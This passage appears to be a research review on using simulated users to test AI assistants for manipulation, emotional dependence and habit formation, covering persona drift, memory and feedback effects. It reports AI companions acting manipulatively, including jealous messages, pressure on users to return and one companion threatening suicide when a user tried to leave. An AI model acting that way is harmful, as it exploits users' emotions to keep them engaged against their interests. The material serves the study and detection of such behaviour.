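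When a persona gives mainly demographics, the model may fill in the rest with a stereotype. Zhang and Ma point out that describing someone as 65 years old may also suggest retirement, poor health or a low income. A developer who compares simulated users aged 25 and 65 may therefore attribute a result to age when these other traits caused it.

Peng and colleagues used longer questionnaires, but their full twins still gave answers much closer to those of demographic twins than to those of the people themselves. Park and colleagues combined interviews with survey answers, and the resulting twins matched the person they modelled 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a demographic prediction. Twins built from a short self-written paragraph instead matched the demographic prediction more often, by 15.6 points.

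The twins studied by Peng and colleagues were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In Park and colleagues' data, the gap in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points with demographic personas and 2.7 with combined personas. As a group, the twins in the 19 studies were more likely than people to say that others can be trusted, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A test of how an assistant wins trust would therefore start from the wrong level of trust.

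Simulated people also differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues measured. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated GSS answers was 70% of the human spread when personas were built from demographics and 87% when they were built from interviews and survey answers combined. In the games, the figures were 26% and 55%, respectively.

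The loss of variation matters most for rare, severe effects. Suppose an assistant shifts people's beliefs by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 and a bell-curve distribution. About 23 people in 1,000 would move by more than 25 points. A simulation with 70% of that spread would show two such cases, and one with 87% would show 11. Running the same twins again would not restore the missing cases, because interview-based twins gave the same GSS answer 96% of the time in a repeat run, compared with 80% for people.

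### The privacy cost of an interview

The interviews that improved the personas covered arrests, drug use, mental health, debts and family relationships. A pseudonym does little to hide the identity of someone who has told their life story. Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. They warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the data than current ones can. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask to have their data removed.

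The researchers have not released the interviews or the twins built from them, and the consent terms allow only academic use. A company that wanted interview-based users for its own safety tests would have to conduct new interviews. Outsiders also cannot fully check how much the transcripts overlap with the test questions. Peng and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier version, and the researchers' own analysis of the overlap in the current version answers it only in part.

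Developers could reduce the risk by collecting less data. Twins built from survey answers alone matched as many GSS answers as twins built from interviews, and interview summaries worked almost as well as full transcripts. Neither result shows how much detail a twin would need to predict susceptibility to manipulation. A twin that predicted it well would be sensitive data, because anyone with access could test different forms of pressure on it before approaching the real person.

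## Emotional dependence and habit when the simulated user has no life outside the chat

A long interview can give a simulator detailed information about a person, but the simulated user still exists only during the chat. Habit and emotional dependence develop partly between conversations, when a person feels lonely at work, notices a notification, cancels a dinner or decides to delete the app.

### How a habit forms

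A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action. Once the link forms, meeting the cue is enough to trigger the action automatically (Gardner, 2024, *What is habit and how can it be used*). Someone who opens a companion app to talk every night after getting into bed may eventually open it without deciding to.

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed this process in 96 volunteers, most of them postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy action to repeat after the same daily event, such as eating fruit with lunch. For 84 days, they reported whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt. The researchers turned these ratings into a score from 0 to 42 and fitted a curve to each person's scores:

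y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is automaticity on day x, a is the level at which it plateaus, b is the distance from the starting level to that plateau, and c is the speed of the rise. Each repetition adds less than the one before.

The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. Those 39 took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their plateau (range 18 to 254). Any figure above 84 days is an extrapolation. Most of the people with a poor fit had repeated the action less often, so the median describes people who kept repeating it.

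In 30 days, automaticity completes 72% of its rise at the median speed of 0.042, but only 26% at the slowest speed in the group, 0.010. A 30-day simulation such as TSJ would end before many habits had settled, even if the simulated user formed them at a human pace. Chatting may become automatic sooner than eating fruit, since people can open an app many times a day.

A simulation without missed days also can't reproduce the effects of gaps on habit. Missing one day lowered the score by only 0.29 points, and the score recovered once the person repeated the action. But Lally and colleagues cite a study of exercise in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to continue.

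### How dependence develops

Dependence can begin when talking to a chatbot eases someone's loneliness or worry, which makes them more likely to turn to it the next time they feel bad. They may come to crave it when they can't use it. They may also see less of their friends and neglect other ways of coping, until the chatbot is their main source of comfort.

Emotional dependence doesn't require a routine. One person might chat every morning out of habit and hardly notice if the app shut down, while another might use it only after arguments but feel unable to cope without it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* therefore defines overreliance as reliance that is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy, regardless of the amount of use. A tester can't judge whether a simulated user's reliance is exclusive if the user has nobody else to rely on.

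### What the chat leaves out

Both processes depend on things that a chat-only simulator lacks:

| Missing element | Its part in habit | Its part in dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Time between sessions | Spreads repetition over days and weeks | Gives craving time to build or fade |
| Cues | Trigger the action | Remind the person of the need for relief |
| Fatigue | Makes people act without thinking, or go to sleep instead | Can worsen the mood that leads to another late chat |
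| Other people | Interrupt the routine or join in | Offer support that the chatbot may displace |
| Competing activities | Take up the usual time for a chat | Give the person something to neglect |
| Option not to return | Lets repetition weaken or stop | Makes it possible to try to quit and fail |

Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, add influences that users do not control, including subscription prices, content rules and unannounced model updates. The framework is theoretical and offers no new data, but it helps separate what a chat can reproduce from what it can't. For example, they point out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so it is effectively a different chatbot by the five-hundredth conversation than it was in the tenth. A long simulated run can include this adaptation because it happens within the chat. A price rise is harder to simulate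 because the simulated user would need a limited budget and other uses for the money.

A designer can write outside events into the prompt, such as a friend cancelling dinner. This gives the simulated user something to talk about, but because the designer has already decided that the dinner won't happen, the assistant can't be the reason the user missed it.

### A week with every session scheduled

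Ruth is an invented user who works shifts in a warehouse and lives alone. The table shows how many times a day she would open each of two companion apps if she could choose. App A answers her and lets her leave, while app B sends notifications and asks her to come back. The last column shows how often the test harness, the program that runs the simulation, starts a session, which is once every evening for either app.

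| Day | Rest of Ruth's day | App A | App B | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Quiet evening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Late shift, then bed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wednesday | Dinner with a friend | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thursday | Quiet evening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | Argument with her sister | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Saturday | Day trip with friends | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sunday | Free day | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 8 | 7 |

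Ruth opens app B almost three times as often as app A, but the harness records seven sessions with each because it fixes the frequency of use before either app sends a message. It also misses what B displaces, because the simulated Ruth has no life outside the chat. Ruth answers a notification from B in the middle of dinner on Wednesday, and on Sunday she talks to B instead of phoning her sister to make up.

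The schedule also distorts measures taken inside the chat. Suppose each session with either app raises Ruth's attachment by one point. In a real week, she would gain three points with A and eight with B. In the simulation, she gains seven with both, so the developer concludes that the apps are equally risky.

### Companions in daily life

The events in Ruth's week outside the chat resemble those that users of AI companions describe. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had entered a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared screenshots of their chats.

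One woman who had a boyfriend began calling him her "boy best friend" in chats with her companion after it reacted jealously. While she was visiting her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and saying it could be better than him. Another companion told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear about his day once he had finished studying that night. This linked the next chat to a daily event, much as the volunteers in the habit study linked fruit to lunch.

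Several participants had tried to leave. One decided to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her hesitate. Another wanted to leave the Kindroid app but went back because his companions' moving faces were so lifelike. A third wanted to end things with a possessive companion, which then threatened to kill itself. She was then afraid to try another AI relationship. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, four of them within three months. All ten that continued had lasted at least three months.

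Money also affected use. One participant said that arguments with her companion quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay to continue. A simulated user with unlimited messages would never have to decide whether to pay to make up with the companion.

These accounts are good evidence of what a realistic simulation would need to include, but not of how often such things happen. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through social media, and some had already posted publicly about their companions. For the "diaries", participants chose old or recent chats to illustrate 13 prompts rather than keeping daily records, so the screenshots can't show how often anyone opened an app or what they gave up to use it.

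### Simulated towns

One possible remedy is to simulate the rest of the user's life. An early proposal for testing AI companions was inspired by Smallville, a 2023 simulation of a town with 25 language-model residents who kept memories and planned their days. After its designers suggested a Valentine's Day party, the residents spread invitations over two simulated days and coordinated when to arrive. The proposal was to give an AI companion to a resident of a similar town and watch for changes in the resident's attitudes and behaviour over several simulated weeks.

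A simulated Ruth in such a town could skip dinner with a friend to talk to her companion, and researchers could count how often she did. They could also run the same town without the companion to see how often she stayed home anyway. TSJ adds new events to each simulated day, but its users can't choose to spend the evening elsewhere.

However, the friend would also be a language model. If it were as agreeable as the simulated users in *PRISM-X*, it might forgive every cancelled dinner, and Ruth would lose nothing by neglecting it. Real friends may stop calling, which leaves a person with fewer alternatives to the chatbot. Those who proposed the method warned that simulated residents could be poor models of human users. They thought it might be better suited to studying the companion's behaviour than its effects on people.

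A simulated town therefore needs its own comparison with real people before anyone uses it to measure dependence. The first check could leave out the AI companion and test whether residents sleep, work, see friends and get bored about as much as people do. A town could pass this check and still be wrong about how a companion changes those routines. Testing that would require records of people's routines with and without a companion.

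### What people do across settings

Language models struggle to predict behaviour even within a single app. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. It covers videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and search. A model receives a user's profile, history and current situation, then predicts what the user did next, such as whether they liked a video or how long they watched.

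The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. The annotators were reading strangers' histories, so their score is not an upper limit on how predictable the users were. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025.

Researchers in one study argue that behaviour depends on links between settings. They used a model to trace 180 purchases and similar actions back through each user's history, then checked the results by hand. In 81.8% of cases, the path crossed more than one setting, and over 60% of decisions relied on something from more than three days earlier. A simulator that sees only one kind of activity would miss these links.

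But this method may exaggerate them. The histories contain about 8,000 actions on average, so a search for anything related to a purchase will often find something whether or not it influenced the buyer. Tracing products that the same users saw but did not buy would show how often such paths turn up by chance.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence that personal history matters. The researchers measured how well the open model Qwen3-235B could distinguish cases where a user acted from cases where they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with another user's, so the profile and current situation were almost useless without the history. The experiment doesn't isolate the links between settings, which would require comparing a history from all five settings with an equally long one from a single setting.

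Adding more of a person's life to the prompt may not be enough. For users with very long histories, letting a model read 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000 did not consistently improve its predictions. Summarising the history or retrieving relevant parts helped only modestly. All five settings belong to one app, Kuaishou, so even the full record includes friends, sleep and work only where they leave a trace there.

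OmniBehavior also points to a problem with letting simulated users decide when to chat. Real users responded positively, such as by liking or buying something, in fewer than 10% of cases, and the simulators overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. If simulators also overestimate how often people open a companion app, a simulated Ruth who is free to stay away will still come back too often.

### Who leaves

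Leaving is difficult to simulate even within one conversation. In Chen's study of matchmaking customers, the simulator often kept talking where real customers withdrew. For example, where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer asked how much the service cost.

Letting the simulator be uninterested did not solve this, because it also made the simulator too reluctant when playing people who later bought. Chen required the simulator to write a message each time, so the study measured the reluctance expressed in those messages and did not test whether a simulated customer would stop replying.

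In a test of dependence, it matters who quits as well as how many. Suppose 100 people try a companion, 60 quit in the first week, and the 40 who stay include all 20 who are prone to dependence. A simulator that made 60 users quit at random would match the human dropout rate but keep only about eight of the 20 users prone to dependence.

Developers could instead copy the timing of sessions from real users. If someone opened a companion on Monday, twice on Thursday and never again, their simulated counterpart would do the same. This would give the simulated users a realistic amount of exposure, accounting for those who quit. But the schedule would come from people using a different assistant or an earlier version, so it could not show whether the assistant being tested makes users return more often.

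### Whether language is enough

A defender of chat-only testing could reply that dependent people reveal their dependence in what they write. If so, a judge could detect it in a transcript without knowing about the person's life outside the chat.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* provides some evidence that open language models can recognise signs of overreliance on companion chatbots. It annotated 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI for 14 related behaviours, then tested whether the models could find the same ones. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup met the study's standard. The models could usually recognise when users expressed distress about the bond, deferred to the AI's judgement about their feelings, or described the AI as the only one who could meet their needs.

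The models failed to detect two behaviours, not needing to talk to other people and returning compulsively, which are the ones closest to displacement and loss of control. The annotators found only five examples of the first and one of the second, so the test provides little evidence about whether models could learn to detect them. The examples may be rare because people don't mention these behaviours in the chat. A user may not say that this is their tenth visit today, but the app's log would show it.

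The logs in this study were too limited to check for emotional dependence or habit. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of their histories covered about two and a half hours or less. Most signs of overreliance also came from a few people, and five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any.

The detectors would also raise more false alarms in ordinary use than in the test, where one message in five showed the target behaviour. Suppose that in the test a detector found 80% of the messages expressing emotional dependence, and 80% of its alerts were correct. Only 1.4% of all the users' messages in the study expressed such dependence. If the detector wrongly flagged other messages at the same rate as in the test, only about 18% of its alerts would be correct. The true figure might be higher because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult.

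Even an excellent detector would not make the simulated user a valid subject. When a person writes that they have nobody else to talk to, they give evidence about their life that a researcher can check by asking about their friends. A simulated user has no life outside the chat to check, and the same words may come from its persona. *PRISM-X* found that simulated users sought a relationship with the assistant from their first message.

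Researchers could test how much can be learned from people's language by comparing the donors' annotated dependence with the answers they already gave to the survey by Hwang and colleagues about attachment to a companion. App logs and a few questions about sleep and social contact would show what the transcripts miss. Even if language predicted those outcomes well in people, testers would still have to show that simulated users produce the same language in response to the same assistants.

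### What a chat-only test can measure

The outcomes fall into three groups according to how much they depend on life outside the conversation.

| Outcome | Can a chat-only simulator measure it? |
|---|---|
| Assistant pleads, threatens or changes the subject when a user says goodbye | Yes, for the situations tested |
| Assistant discourages contact with friends or family | Yes, for the situations tested |
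| User expresses need, or distress at an announced shutdown | Only after a comparison with people |
| User says they intend to return | Only after a comparison with people |
| How often the user returns, and after which cues | No |
| Whether opening the app has become automatic | No |
| Craving between sessions | No |
| Lost sleep, or less time with other people | No |
| Quitting, or returning after an attempt to quit | No |

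The first two concern the assistant's conduct. A developer could have simulated users tell every new version of a companion that they are leaving, for reasons Chen and Hiniker describe, such as no longer needing support after an exam. If the companion threatens suicide to keep a user from leaving, the developer has found a serious fault without having to predict whether a real person would have stayed.

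## How errors grow over many sessions

The paired studies of belief cover only one session. In a longer run, errors from earlier sessions carry over into later ones, a problem Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift.

### A small difference repeated twenty times

Suppose an assistant argues for the same false claim in every session. Each time, people close 5% of the remaining distance between their belief and the assistant's position, while a simulator closes 8%. After n sessions, people have closed 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the original distance and the simulator 1 − 0.92ⁿ. The gap between them grows from 3% of the original distance after one session to about 17% after twenty. The last column of the table describes a second simulator, which also closes 8% each time but then loses a fifth of its total shift before the next session.

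| Sessions | People | Fast simulator | Simulator that returns towards neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 57% | 23% |
| 20 | 64% | 81% | 24% |

A one-session comparison would probably miss the fast simulator's error. If users start 60 points from the assistant's position, people and simulated users differ by only 1.8 points after one session. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study would need about 480 people and 480 simulated users to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Simulated users also pass the halfway point to the assistant's position earlier, in session 9 rather than session 14 for people.

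The second simulator is more accurate than the first for the first five sessions. It then levels off at 24%, so a developer might conclude that the assistant's influence is limited when real people's beliefs would keep shifting. Subtracting the results of a harmless assistant would not recover the missing effect, because simulated users who start neutral and hear no argument stay neutral. But the flat curve doesn't prove the simulator is wrong, since people's beliefs may also fade between sessions.

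When a simulated user starts with a strong false belief, the return to neutral weakens that belief whatever the assistant does. A harmless assistant therefore appears to correct the belief, and one that reinforces it may appear to have no effect.

### Two copies of one persona become different people

If a simulator's errors vary with the assistant it talks to, they can distort even a comparison that looks controlled. For example, a developer can give two copies of a simulator the same persona and have each talk to a different assistant. This resembles a randomised trial with identical groups, but *The Illusion of Intervention*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, explains why the groups may not stay identical.

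A persona such as "30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills the gaps with whatever fits the conversation. This can cause user drift, an unintended change in who the simulated user is. In the researchers' example, one health coach discusses exercise in technical terms and another in general terms. The man talking to the first coach may become a serious athlete, while the man talking to the second may become someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

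The researchers attribute the problem to training data. In ordinary life, athletes are more likely to seek out technical coaches, so a technical conversation is evidence that someone is an athlete. A model that has learned this pattern applies it even when the developer, rather than the user, chose the coach.

L stands for the traits in the persona, X for all of the user's traits, and A for the assistant. A trial with people averages the outcome over the same distribution of traits, P(X | L), for both assistants, but a simulation averages it over P(X | A, L), which can differ between the two assistants. The effect observed in the simulation is then the true effect plus a selection bias.

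Suppose half of the real people who fit a persona are lonely. On a 0–100 scale of attachment, lonely people score 60 with a plain assistant and the others score 40, and a warm assistant adds 2 points for everyone. A trial with people would find an effect of 2 points. In the simulation, the warm assistant's questions lead the model to play a lonely user 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the plain assistant. The averages are 58 and 48, so the simulated effect is 10 points, and 8 of them come from the warm assistant having more lonely users. If the warm assistant instead led the model to play lonely users less often, the simulation could hide a real effect.

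The drift could compound over many sessions. If a simulated woman tells the warm assistant that she has always been alone, that statement may stay in her memory, and the language model playing her would then treat it as evidence of who she is. The experiments in *The Illusion of Intervention* lasted at most a few turns, so they don't show how fast this would happen.

### Questions whose answers should not change

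Negative control outcomes, a method from epidemiology, can detect user drift. These are measurements that the treatment cannot affect but that depend on traits that might differ between groups. A conversation about books can't change a person's race, so if simulated users report different races after talking to different assistants, the conversations have changed who is being simulated.

The researchers measure the change with the total variation distance. They find the share of users who gave each answer in the two conditions, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total. If 70% of users say they are white and 30% say they are Black after one conversation, and the split is 50–50 after the other, the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common.

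They tested six models as simulated users in three settings, starting from personas that specified only age and sex. In the first, the user read a statement that favoured either strict border security or making immigration enforcement a lower priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In the other two, a recommendation assistant praised or criticised a book or film for several turns, and the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls included race, citizenship and political party. For most models, each setting had 100 personas with 30 runs per condition, but Gemini 3 Flash had 10 personas with five runs. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

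Before any correction, the simulated populations differed substantially between conditions across models and settings. In the film setting, the two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little. They were also the worst at recalling their personas after a conversation about books. The researchers suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. Six models are too few to establish this, and Gemma-3-4B drifted more than the others in the survey.

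Some of the measured distance is noise. Even if nothing has drifted, a question with two equally likely answers produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with five. Averaging over many personas doesn't remove this noise, because the distance can't be negative. Some of the controls are also doubtful. The survey asked about the priority of dealing with terrorism, and a statement about national security might change a person's answer. Race and citizenship are safer controls, though they may miss drift in traits such as loneliness.

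### Filling in the persona

The proposed correction adds detail to the persona so that the model has less to make up. After the conversations, the researchers ask the simulated users about further traits, choose one answer at random from the two conditions combined, and add it to the persona in both. They then rerun the conversations with no record of the earlier ones. They added as many as 26 facts this way, two at a time. Six were demographic, such as income and religion, and 20 came from questions about the subject of the experiment, such as how users choose books.

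In the survey, drift fell during the procedure, but in several models it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. Questions about the subject reduced it further. In the book and film settings, the correction worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates.

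An estimate that has stopped changing can still be wrong. Some traits always remain unspecified, and a model may forget or ignore the traits in its prompt. Specifying more traits can also change the population as a whole, even if it makes the two groups more alike. The study had no human trial to compare with, so it doesn't show whether the corrected effects were closer to the effects on people. Gemini 3 Flash hardly responded to the political statements, probably because its developer trained it to stay neutral on sensitive topics, and adding traits would not correct that.

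Manipulation tests need extra care because researchers collect the new traits after the conversation, when the assistant may already have changed them. For example, a user's reported loneliness after a month with an AI companion may be partly due to the companion. Writing that loneliness into both personas as a starting trait would remove some of the effect under study. The added facts should be ones the assistant cannot change, such as whether the user grew up with siblings.

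### Traits that fade in a long conversation

A simulated user can lose its assigned traits even when its conversation partner is neutral. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this loss, known as persona drift, in 1,200 conversations. In each 28-message conversation, a simulated student with ADHD told a neutral friend about the school day. Four judge models, which did not see the persona, rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth message.

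| Correction during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | Not applicable |
| Brief reminder of the persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona repeated | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instructions about specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the decline after the eighth message, when the corrections could begin to work. Without correction, roughly 8 of the 20 points were lost by that message, so keeping sessions short doesn't prevent persona drift. Correcting only after signs of drift appeared worked no better overall than correcting on a fixed schedule.

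The 87% may overstate how well the best method works, because a monitoring model wrote each instruction after reading the simulated student's scores on the 18 symptoms, and the judges then rated those same symptoms. The study also had no real students for comparison, and someone with ADHD might show fewer signs of it after describing a difficult lesson.

In a manipulation test, the same correction could erase the change being measured. If the simulated user's original profile included trust or dependence, an instruction to return to that profile would also undo any growth in them. Testers could apply the correction only to the user's manner of speaking, so that belief, trust and dependence remain free to change.

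Asking simulated users about themselves does not reliably reveal persona drift. As *Stable Personas* (2026) points out, a simulator has the persona text in its context when it answers, so it can report the right symptoms after it has stopped showing them. Negative controls avoid this problem by using questions about traits that the persona leaves out.

### What the simulator remembers

At the start of each new session, the tester has to decide what the simulated user remembers. The simplest choice is to provide the full transcript of earlier sessions, but this gives the user a far better memory than a person has. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tomlin and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. Every model could repeat 20 digits, while people managed about seven on average. Telling the models to act like people with limited memory made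 little difference on most tasks. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) describes people who misremembered earlier steps in an app, a mistake that a model with the saved history didn't make.

A simulated user with a perfect memory might notice that the assistant's claim in session 15 contradicts what it said in session 2. A person who had forgotten session 2 would not, so the test could understate the risk. A long transcript may also weaken the persona. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), eight characters held 100-turn conversations, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how faithful they stayed to their personas. They scored 3.61 with a fixed prompt and the full history, and 4.48 when the program periodically refreshed their memory.

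A summary is shorter but loses details. The simulated users in *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), for example, receive a summary of the facts established in earlier sessions. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested two systems that rewrite conversations as memory entries and found that longer sessions produced fewer and less informative entries. It was hard to control which details survived. A summary also loses details only when it is written, whereas a person's memory keeps fading and a reminder can bring some of it back.

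People also misremember what they hear. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 201 adults listened to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit, and answered questions immediately afterwards. They answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Restating each fact raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2 points.

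Some simulators with a limited memory matched people's overall accuracy and the size of both effects, but none had difficulty with the same questions as people. People accepted at least one false statement in 28.7% of their answers, while most models instead failed to recognise true ones. The extra passage widened this difference by leading people to accept more false statements and the typical model to recognise fewer true ones. If an assistant contradicts a doctor's advice, a person may later confuse the two pieces of advice, while a simulator is more likely to forget one.

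Simulators that forgot facts at random matched the human averages as well as simulators that selected which facts to keep, so matching the averages is weak evidence of a realistic memory. Leong and colleagues also tested memory right after each passage, so we can infer little from their results about what someone retains a week later.

The tester can also store the user's condition separately from the conversation. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) updates a stored memory after every session over simulated weeks or months. *Why Bother Me Again?* stores impressions that leave out the subject matter, exact numbers and dates, much as a person may remember how someone treated them but not what they discussed. Like stored beliefs, these impressions fade only if the program makes them fade.

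Errors in a stored score also add up. Suppose a model updates a user's attachment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each session and overstates each change by 0.02. After 20 sessions, the score is 0.4 too high for every user. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 per session grow more slowly, to a standard deviation of about 0.22 for one user (0.05 × √20). They largely cancel out in the average of many users but still make individual trajectories unreliable.

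### When the user and the assistant change each other

In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) analyses mathematically what happens to a test when the user and the assistant respond to each other. In one example, a company compares an old and a new writing assistant by how often users accept a draft. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails. On difficult ones, the new assistant succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%.

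The new assistant also writes excellent routine emails more often, which encourages people to try difficult ones. In the second round, 80 of its 90 remaining users ask for a difficult email, compared with 10 of the old assistant's 90. The new assistant's success rate falls to 72.2%, while the old assistant's is 83.3%, so the new assistant looks worse in a live trial even though it is at least as good at both tasks.

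Li therefore separates comparing the assistants on the same requests from comparing each on the requests its own behaviour produces. The two comparisons must rank the assistants the same way if the difference in success rate on the same requests is at least as large as the change in the mix of requests multiplied by the range of the new assistant's success rates. On the old assistant's second-round requests, the new assistant's success rate is 4.4 percentage points higher. The mix changes by 78% and the range is 20 points, so the threshold is 15.6 points. Since 4.4 is below this threshold, the rankings could differ, and in this case they do.

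A manipulation test can fail in a similar way. Suppose a plain assistant and a warm one both manipulate the user in 10% of replies to personal confidences and 1% of other replies. If people confide in 20% of their messages to the plain assistant and 60% of those to the warm one, the plain assistant manipulates them in 2.8% of replies and the warm one in 6.4%. A simulated user that confides in 60% of its messages to either assistant would produce a rate of 6.4% for both. The test would miss the difference because the simulated user does not respond to warmth, much as simulated users in *PRISM-X* failed to reproduce the feedback between people and assistants.

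Li also models the strength of the feedback. Let g be the share of a change in one of the assistant's replies that carries over, through the user, to its next reply. If g is below 1, a constant push eventually has 1/(1 − g) times its initial effect. If g is 0.8 for people and 0.9 for simulated users, the final effects are 5 and 10 times the initial one, so a small error in responsiveness doubles the final effect. Stronger feedback also makes averages noisier. At g = 0.8, the variance of one user's average over a long run is about 25 times what it would be if the user did not adapt. Li presents this linear model as a simplification. Real ratings have limits, and the model has not been fitted to conversations with people.

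The assistant being tested can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations and found that they moved furthest from the usual assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and little in coding and writing. Tests of emotional dependence rely on therapy-like conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that shortening the context did not reliably undo the assistant's drift in long coding sessions. If a simulated user raises emotional subjects more often than people do, a tester may see drift in the assistant that most people would never cause.

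### Checks that need no new human data

Developers can find many of these errors without recruiting human participants. Such checks can show that a simulator is unstable, but they can't show that a stable simulator changes the way people do.

- Run the same assistant in both conditions. Any difference shows how much the results vary by chance, including the distances on negative controls.
- Run a neutral assistant for all 20 sessions with users who start at 20, 50 and 80 on the belief scale. If they all end near 50, the simulator is returning to neutral.
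- Ask about traits that the persona omits and the assistant can't change, before the first session and again after sessions 5, 10 and 20. The questions should go to a copy of the user.
- Have judges rate the user's behaviour without seeing the persona. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* did this with three judge models in 3,952 conversations and compared their ratings with the user's own.
- Measure how far the user's answers about its concerns, emotions and motivations move from those it gave before the conversation, as *SPASM* (2026) does. This check needs a neutral assistant, because a manipulative one may really change the user's emotions.
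- Repeat the run with a transcript, a summary and a stored state. If the assistants change places in the ranking, the result depends on the choice of memory.
- Send the user messages from one assistant's run to the other assistant, and compare its replies with those in its own run. This separates differences in the assistants' behaviour from differences in what the simulated users asked.

A developer can also rerun the test with different rates of belief change. If an assistant passes when users close 5% of the distance in each session but fails when they close 8%, the decision depends on the rate in real people, which the simulation can't supply.

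## Simulators trained on human data or built to hold back

Most simulators in the earlier comparisons were general-purpose assistants prompted with a description of a person to play. Some researchers have instead trained models to behave like users, or added rules about what a simulated user will reveal. Their simulators sound more like people, and some also react more like people when an assistant performs poorly. But these researchers have not shown that a simulated user changes over weeks the way a person does.

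### Learning to write like a user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They used 343,951 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o first summarised what each person wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM then learned to predict the person's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to give a stop signal where the person had ended the conversation.

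| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Likelihood of human authorship, from an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy in stopping where people stopped (F1 score, 0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | Not applicable |
| Refusals when the assistant suggests a different task | 71.0% | 94.7% | Not measured |

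The first three gains concern style, and the fourth concerns a decision within one conversation. In the last row, the assistant responded to the simulated user's question by saying it was unsure and offering to help with something else. Naous and colleagues counted refusing that offer as success, but the result is harder to interpret because they did not make the same offers to people, who might sometimes accept. A simulator that is harder to divert than people would make a manipulative assistant look safer than it is.

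UserLM also learned better when it started from a base model than from one already trained as a helpful assistant. This suggests, more directly than the earlier comparisons did, that assistant training makes it harder for a model to imitate users, or at least their wording.

As an assistant on maths and programming problems, GPT-4o scored an average of 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they have no score with people as users on the same problems. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tests, the assistant did worse with simulators trained to imitate users than with people, so a trained simulator can also make the assistant's job too hard.

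In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and gave it a profile, which is a style guide based on one real user. GPT-4o wrote 7,275 profiles from WildChat conversations. Each contains up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples from the person's messages. A judge model compared 600 simulated conversations with the real ones on five traits. The average share of matches rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one.

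All of this gain came from four traits: manner, writing style, pacing and how the person shared information. The average match rate for these traits rose from about 7% to 33%. Technical knowledge, the fifth trait, matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile.

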